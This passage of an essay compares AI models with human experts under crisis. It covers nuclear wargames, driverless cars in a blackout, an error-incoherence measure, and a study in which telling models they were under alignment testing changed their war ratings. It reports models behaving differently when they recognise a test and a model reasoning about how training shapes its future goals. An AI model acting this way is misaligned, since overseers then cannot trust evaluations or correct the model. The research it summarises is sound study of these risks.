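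### Sticking to an old pattern

GPT-5.2's rivals were slow to allow for this change. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier threat, which Claude interpreted as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". Claude also noted that desperation might make GPT-5.2 bolder, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear attack and won.

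This resembles fixation, since Claude had noticed the danger and kept its explanation anyway. Payne concludes that the models often recognised warning signs but still forecast restraint. However, he chose these forecasts knowing how the games had ended. A rival that has held back for ten turns will usually hold back on the eleventh, so the forecast may have been reasonable even though it was wrong. In another of Payne's examples, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and all-out war followed. But GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning, which the accident rule turned into war, so Gemini's forecast was closer to GPT-5.2's choice than the outcome suggests.

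The models also took risks they had just identified. Playing against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from using that knowledge to choose. The distinction also fits the bushfire experts who reversed their forecasts when the context changed.

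Altered puzzles test for learned patterns more directly, because the researcher knows that the familiar answer is wrong. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in an accident, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Shelly Soffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the surgeon was the father. In the same year, Jonathan Kim and colleagues wrote medical questions designed to trigger the Einstellung effect. Models including OpenAI's o1 did worse on them than doctors and were overconfident. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the results show that trained models can make this mistake, but not how often current ones do.

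### Cars that stopped to ask

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many of the city's traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. California's public utilities regulator said it was looking into what had happened.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests that the answers came late, so an observer might have thought the stopped cars did not know what to do.

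The cars behaved more like the office workers in the twin towers who looked for information before leaving than like a stunned passenger. Requesting information was sensible for any one car, but it caused trouble when a whole fleet with the same rule met the same problem at once, which is much less likely with human drivers.

### Failing differently each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied erratic failure by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

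error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a reactor needs 100 litres of water a second, and a model sets the flow to 70 on half of its runs and 110 on the other half. The average is 90, so bias² is 10² = 100. Each setting is 20 away from the average, so the variance is 20² = 400. The total error is 500, and the incoherence, which is the share due to variance, is 80 per cent. A model that set the flow to 80 every time would have an error of 400 and no incoherence. The operators at Three Mile Island were closer to the second model, because they steadily held the flow too low.

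Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a run may be long because it has gone astray.

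Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but they were about as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, reveals little about danger. If a model's error fell from 500 to 10, with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, its incoherence would rise to 90 per cent. In a reply to the critique, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure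 combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The measure also cannot distinguish a learned pattern from a calculation. It registers bias both when a model applies the wrong rule every time and when a model skilfully pursues the wrong goal. It also does not capture the inconsistency of the anaesthesia residents who jumped between diagnoses, because this occurred within a single performance that nobody could rerun.

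### People and models in the same exercises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models and students received the same briefings and lists of actions. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

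Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did by the second round. This doesn't mean the models chose badly, because the students were not experts and another group of students might also have disagreed with them. Agreement was highest in the exercise about an American wildfire, the closest of the four to the emergencies that fire commanders face, and lowest in one about rivalry in the Arctic.

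Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that three older models also accepted more civilian harm as simulated conflicts went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The increase could be a gradual loss of restraint or a response to a worsening crisis.

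An older comparison did use experts. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security specialists and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the specialists and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Framing still seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the exercises with students. In the exercises, the models mostly justified their actions in terms of stability and cooperation and showed little adversarial reasoning, whereas Payne's models discussed how to exploit a rival's weakness. A result from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would do in another.

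### When a model recognises a test

A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

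That sentence lowered every model's average rating, and the overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterward. Even so, the models did not clearly give more weight to civilians. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings, the effect of civilian deaths hardly changed, while the effects of success, domestic support, military deaths and economic cost shrank.

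The extra sentence changed none of the forecasts about the war, so a model that weighed the war's consequences by fixed values should have given the same rating with or without it. The models may reasonably have read the sentence as an instruction about which values to apply. They may also have been considering the consequences of their answer rather than those of the war. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceptive, and the experiment can't show what a model intended.

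*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can reason about the consequences of its own answers. In transcripts that Højmark and Newman reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. Nobody had asked it to consider this, and the tasks did not mention training. This reasoning involved a longer chain of consequences than most fire commanders reported. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

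Reasoning of this kind can also start from a misreading of the situation. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions.

All this weakens the evidence from simulated crises, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. A model may be more careful than in real use if it recognises a test, or more reckless if it treats the crisis as a game. Pilots in simulators also know they are being tested, but one sentence would probably not change their priorities this much.

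### Which human findings carry over

Startle is a bodily reaction that a model does not have. It has no pulse or muscles, so a routine that begins with a deep breath has no physical reaction to calm. The findings on surprise are more relevant, because a model may also have to replace an explanation that no longer fits.

Fixation should also be a risk for trained AI systems, because it does not depend on emotion. The simulated doctor that kept a wrong diagnosis was only a set of equations, and any system that learns to give too much weight to its first explanation could make the same mistake. The same remedies may also help, particularly testing an explanation step by step and checking it against an independent source.

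Broader training should make fewer emergencies new to an AI system. The pumping station fire baffled the local crews but not the specialists, and a model trained on specialists' reports starts with some of their knowledge. But reading about a fire provides none of the quick feedback that makes a commander's intuition trustworthy. Broader knowledge also gives a model, like a human expert, more familiar answers that nearly fit a new emergency.

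The finding that someone new to a situation can break a fixation needs the most care, because a second copy of the same model has learned the same patterns. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several runs reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Averaging four independent runs of the model that ordered 70 or 110 litres would cut its variance from 400 to 100 and its total error from 500 to 200. Averaging even a thousand runs of the model that always ordered 80 would not reduce its error. Averaging also has to happen before anyone acts, because nobody can take back a launched missile or water that has already gone into a reactor.

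Prompting models to think about goals and risks seems to help them in somewhat the same way it helped British fire commanders. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model play all the countries in a 14-day crisis. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the average escalation score from 6.4 to 4.6, and asking it to consider de-escalation lowered the score to 2.8. Making its answers less random also reduced escalation, by up to 48 per cent. The de-escalation prompt may have worked mainly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted, and larger models may respond differently.

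Researchers could test several of these ideas together by running the burning-building scenario a thousand times. They would vary the risk of collapse and the harm a collapse would cause, keep everything else the same, and present half the runs as a test and half as a live call. If a model lowered its threshold from 2 to 0.2 per cent only in the runs labelled as a test, its good score would be weak evidence of what it would do at a real fire.
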